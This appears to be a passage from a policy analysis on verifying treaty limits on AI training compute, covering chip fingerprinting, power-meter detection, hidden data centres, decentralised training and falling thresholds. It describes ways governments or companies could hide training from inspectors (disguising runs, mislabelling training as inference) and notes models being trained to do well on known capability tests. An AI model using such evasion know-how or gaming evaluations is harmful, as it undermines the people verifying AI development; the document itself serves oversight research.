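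Baker and colleagues suggest working backwards from what the owner declares. Suppose the owner of those 10,000 chips truthfully declares 1.04 × 10^25 operations, which is 40 percent utilisation. To be safe, the inspectors assume a skilled operator could have reached 50 percent. At that rate, the declared work needs 5.8 million of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours. A cheat could have performed 2.6 × 10^24 undeclared operations in the remaining 1.4 million.

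That gap is negligible compared with a ceiling of 10^26 but is more than twice a ceiling of 10^24. The inspectors could shrink the gap by helping the operator reach the efficiency they assume, or by checking whether the power drawn in the unexplained hours matches the declared work.

All this gives a total for the site. To assign operations to a particular model, the inspectors also need training records they can trust.

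### The 2023 proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how to get such records. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip would save a copy of whatever part of a model was in the chip's memory. It would also store a hash, a short fingerprint that only that copy could have produced. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

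When inspectors found a fingerprint on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript of the training that led to it. The inspectors would test the transcript by repeating parts of that training. A genuine transcript would show the model's size (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D), so the inspectors could calculate its training compute as 6 × N × D.

Inspectors would not have to visit every chip, because a large run leaves fingerprints on many of them. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching an illegal run within 30 days of its end, for chips as fast as an H100:

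| Limit on a run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |

The guarantee covers only training runs that use at least twice the compute limit. Shavit thought that failing to detect a smaller overrun might matter little, because a model's loss falls slowly as compute grows.

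For a worldwide limit of 10^25, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections a year per inspector. Those assumptions imply a need for about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspections is inversely proportional to the limit, so on the same assumptions a limit of 10^24 would need about 2,300 inspectors and 10^23 about 23,000. The world now has about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double those numbers if the chips were as fast as in that estimate.

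The plan also depends on security features that many chips lacked in 2023, when companies had already sold hundreds of thousands. Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Sensors, samples and staff

Researchers have since looked for evidence that does not depend on trusting the chip. Baker and colleagues describe six sources: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify an agreement on its own. For now, a determined government could probably evade the technical measures, and many of the devices have yet to be built or tested. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but they work only if somebody who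 knows about a violation is willing to talk.

Power meters are among the better-studied sensors. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, and this rhythm shows up in a building's electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside the operator's control. In five-minute recordings, the simulated meter detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time.

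They then tried eight ways of disguising a run. Only one often evaded the meter for five minutes, and over a day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the runs that used it. In small training experiments, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same loss, so a developer hiding a run would need roughly two to four times as many operations to get the same model.

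These results come entirely from simulated data centres, where the main job took 90 percent of the AI chips' power. A small run inside a large site would presumably be harder to find. The meter also detects a rhythm and does not count operations, so other computing with a similar rhythm sets it off. Inspectors could use it to choose which sites to examine, but not to determine whether a run had passed 10^24 operations.

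A cheat could instead describe training as inference. Inspectors can test for this by rerunning a random sample of the declared answers and checking that the results match exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that the checks would take between a hundred-thousandth and about a six-hundredth of the daily compute of a service as busy as OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many companies' models. The checks would be worthwhile because inference on that scale uses about 4 × 10^23 operations a day, and falsely labelling two and a half days of that compute would be enough to hide a training run of 10^24 operations.

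### Data centres that nobody declares

Inspections work only at sites that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as a treaty figure falls, finding hidden sites becomes impractical before monitoring known sites or tracking new chips does.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

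Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to a company, but its search covered only large sites and identified the buildings housing just 15 percent of all 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a more thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. About a thousand of those could exceed a ceiling of 10^24 operations in a month.

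The next table combines their description of sites with the H100 speed used earlier.

| Hidden site | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 10 megawatts | Large water-cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 9.5 months | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 H100s, 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 7.9 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
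| 100 H100s, 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 9.5 months | 2.9 days |

In the one open study identified, an image classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that tried to conceal its chips might hide 10,000 or more.

A ceiling of 10^26 fits this evidence fairly well, since a site too small for satellites to find would need most of a year or longer to reach it. A site well below the limit of detection could reach 10^24 in only a month. MIRI's reasons for choosing a low figure therefore conflict with the limits on what inspectors can see. Koopmanschap and Barten list two plans, *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, that set the ceiling at 10^27, which would be much easier to verify. But a ceiling that high would not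 offer much protection if dangerous capabilities need less compute.

### Scattered runs and post-training

A developer can also split one training run across many sites. If several companies each contribute a few chips, an inspector who audits only one company has little chance of finding a fingerprint. Shavit proposes an international inspectorate that treats all the world's chips as one stock, but this would require many more inspections and is probably practical only for the largest runs.

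*Agora* (2026) describes a system for pre-training language models over the internet on many separate computers. A central service decides which computers may join, so an inspector who found it could learn who took part. In a peer-to-peer network, the participants admit one another, and the run continues if some of them drop out. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that this leaves no central choke point, though no training system had become fully decentralised when the paper appeared. Slow connections make such runs less efficient, but that matters less as training needs less compute.

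Post-training causes a different problem because it consists of many jobs spread over months. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. An inspector could then account for nearly all of the compute by checking one large run. Now the inspector has to follow a model through each later stage and add up the operations.

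Some of those operations look exactly like ordinary use. A chip performs the same calculations when a model writes its attempts in reinforcement learning as when it answers a customer's question. A company can also save the model's answers to customers and train on them later, so whether the operations count towards the ceiling may depend on a decision the company makes weeks after the chips have finished. Repeating a sample of the answers would confirm that the model wrote them, but would not show whether the company later trained on them.

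### A ceiling that has to fall

If a treaty starts with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and its members want to keep the same capability out of reach, the ceiling after t years must be 10^24 ÷ g^t by the earlier formula, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. The table uses threefold and sixfold yearly gains, the earlier H100 price, and one ordinary server with eight H100s.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Needed after, at threefold gains | Needed after, at sixfold gains | Chip cost of a run | Time on one eight-chip server |
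|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Start | Start | $1.4 million | 9.9 years |
| 10^23 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | $140,000 | 1 year |
| 10^22 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | $14,000 | 36 days |
| 10^21 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | $1,400 | 3.6 days |

If training efficiency triples each year, a treaty figure revised every two years would be nine times too high by the end of each period, or 36 times too high if efficiency grows sixfold each year. Negotiators would have to set the figure that much lower at the start or accept that it will become too high between revisions.

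At 10^23, the ceiling starts to restrict university groups with a good grant. At 10^22, it affects routine research. Meta's small test models for Llama 3 used up to that much compute, and any laboratory with one eight-chip server could break the limit in just over a month. If chips keep getting cheaper at the pace given earlier, a run of 10^22 would cost about $3,500 after 4.2 years.

If a gaming card achieves a fifth of an H100's useful speed, one card needs about four years to perform 10^22 operations, and eight cards need six months. A single card can perform 10^21 operations in less than five months, so governments would have to monitor home computers to enforce a ceiling that low. Shavit considered such monitoring highly unacceptable on ethical grounds. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that limits on compute would probably stop working if one consumer card were enough to train a catastrophically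 dangerous model.

Its estimates of the yearly gain range from 3 to 60. At 60, the ceiling would have to reach 10^22 in little more than a year. But the upper end is the disputed estimate in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*.

Efficiency may also improve more slowly for small runs than for large ones. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public data collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With budgets of 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. Together, these multiply to a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year. At that rate, the ceiling would not have to reach 10^22 for about seven years. The experiments covered only pre-training and fairly easy tests, so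 they probably understate the total gain.

### Restricting research

Governments could slow the decline by restricting research into better methods, as MIRI's draft would. Patel and Han's results show why such a ban would have to cover data as well as model design. If a ban had frozen model design in 2019 but left data alone, the compute needed would still have fallen by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and a tenfold fall would have taken 5.6 years instead of 3.6. The MIRI draft partly restricts research on data, but to enforce this, governments would have to police people who clean and select text, which many companies do for ordinary reasons.

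A research ban is also hard to enforce by limiting hardware. Barnett found that developers could have produced half of the 36 innovations in that study with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Inspectors would have to watch researchers instead of machines. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that few governments attempt this, because of the political and practical difficulties.

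However, in the model used by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, spending on compute drives progress in algorithms, so a cap on compute would slow that progress too. A treaty figure would then last longer without a separate ban. But the model rules out runaway progress from software alone, which is what many supporters of a treaty worry about most.

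### Limiting chips instead of runs

A treaty could limit the size of clusters instead of individual training runs. Inspectors would then count chips, which is easier than working out what each chip did. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Keep the Future Human* would forbid clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, and *A Narrow Path* would set the limit at 10^19. The lower limit corresponds to about 10,000 H100s at full speed, close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect.

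A limit on a cluster's speed only loosely limits its total computation, since the cluster can run for longer. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster at the lower limit performs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. The chip limit must also fall as methods improve, just as a FLOP ceiling must. If methods improve threefold each year, after two years 10,000 chips can do what 90,000 could at the start, so the treaty would have to cut the limit to about 1,100 chips to keep it equally strict. Satellites could no longer find an illegal cluster just above that limit, and members would have to retire or break up equipment they had bought legally.

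The chips themselves could enforce a cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest building tamper-proof operation limits into the hardware, along with licences that expire unless an authority renews them. This would help with future chips but not with most of the 20 million that already exist.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out a way to enforce the AI Futures Project's cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into improving models. The company would log every job, classify it and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Capping a share avoids having to add up one model's operations, since experiments, synthetic data and post-training all count towards the same share.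 But Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot precisely define work that improves models, a problem that California's proposed cap shares. A government that wanted to cheat would also have far more influence over how its own companies label jobs than over the number of chips in a building.

### A trigger, or a figure tied to tests

If crossing the figure only leads to an inspection, errors in the figure do less harm, as with the triggers in existing laws. The drawback is the workload, because by Shavit's method every tenfold cut in the figure requires about ten times as many inspections, and most of the additional projects would be harmless. An inspection also prevents nothing unless the members have agreed on what inspectors may do when they find a dangerous model.

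The plan from Al Ramiah and colleagues to revise the figure after capability tests is better than relying on a forecast of g, because it responds to sudden jumps. But testers would learn of a jump only after somebody had built the model and handed it over. A government whose laboratory had found a much more efficient method would have good reason to withhold that model. Companies can also train models to do well on a known test, which would make the figure fall too fast.

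### What rival states would need

Governments will hesitate to limit their own AI if they cannot check that others are doing the same. Baker and colleagues add that for some risks, a country that limits only its own AI puts itself at a disadvantage and barely reduces the danger. An insecure AI system that would help terrorists anywhere, for example, is about as dangerous whichever country builds it.

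Even with perfect inspection, a single ceiling would affect countries differently. Epoch attributes 1.12 million chips to China without naming an owner. If none of the owners it does name is Chinese, China has about 5.5 percent of the world total. If a few thousand chips were enough to reach the ceiling, the United States would lose much of its advantage in training new models but keep its advantage in running existing ones. That remaining advantage matters more as models gain ability from longer reasoning.

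China might also object because the MIRI draft spares existing models. The country with the best unpublished models when the treaty began would stay ahead, since its rivals could not legally train new models large enough to catch up. A country that is behind has a reason to delay signing until it has caught up, and the leader may prefer to sign early.

Over time, a fixed threshold favours the country with the better methods. Suppose both sides train with exactly 10^24 operations, but one side's methods are two years ahead. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the other side would need 9 × 10^24 operations to train an equally good model. If they become six times as efficient, it would need 3.6 × 10^25. If the leader's methods also improve faster, the gap between their models keeps widening even though both sides comply with the treaty.

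The side that is behind might not believe that its rival is complying. If its own scientists would need at least nine times the permitted compute to build the rival's model, cheating would be the obvious explanation. American officials made a similar mistake when they applied a formula from Nevada to Soviet nuclear tests in different rock. Outsiders recently misjudged Anthropic's training compute by a large factor, even with no treaty at stake.

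To clear itself, the accused government would have to show how it trained the model, which would give away its advantage. Companies already guard such information, as Anthropic's redactions to the METR report show. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely publish even their loss figures. A government is unlikely to be more open with a military rival.

Baker and colleagues propose checking the records on small computer clusters that both sides physically guard. The accused side would load its code and data, the cluster would repeat parts of the training, and only the verdict would leave the cluster. This could keep the method secret while settling whether a particular run stayed below the ceiling. Nobody has yet built such a cluster for this purpose, and each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the chips inside.

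The same secrecy would make it hard to agree on a lower figure. The side with the best methods knows how outdated the ceiling is, but gains by letting others think progress is slow. The other side has reason to demand a large cut but no evidence to support it. If the negotiators rely on published research, they will set the ceiling too high to constrain whoever has the best unpublished methods.

States might tolerate a fair amount of error in the compute count. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, secretly doubling the compute in a run gives the same advantage as about seven and a half months of progress in methods. A two-year lead in methods is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, and inspectors would not detect it even if they verified every operation.
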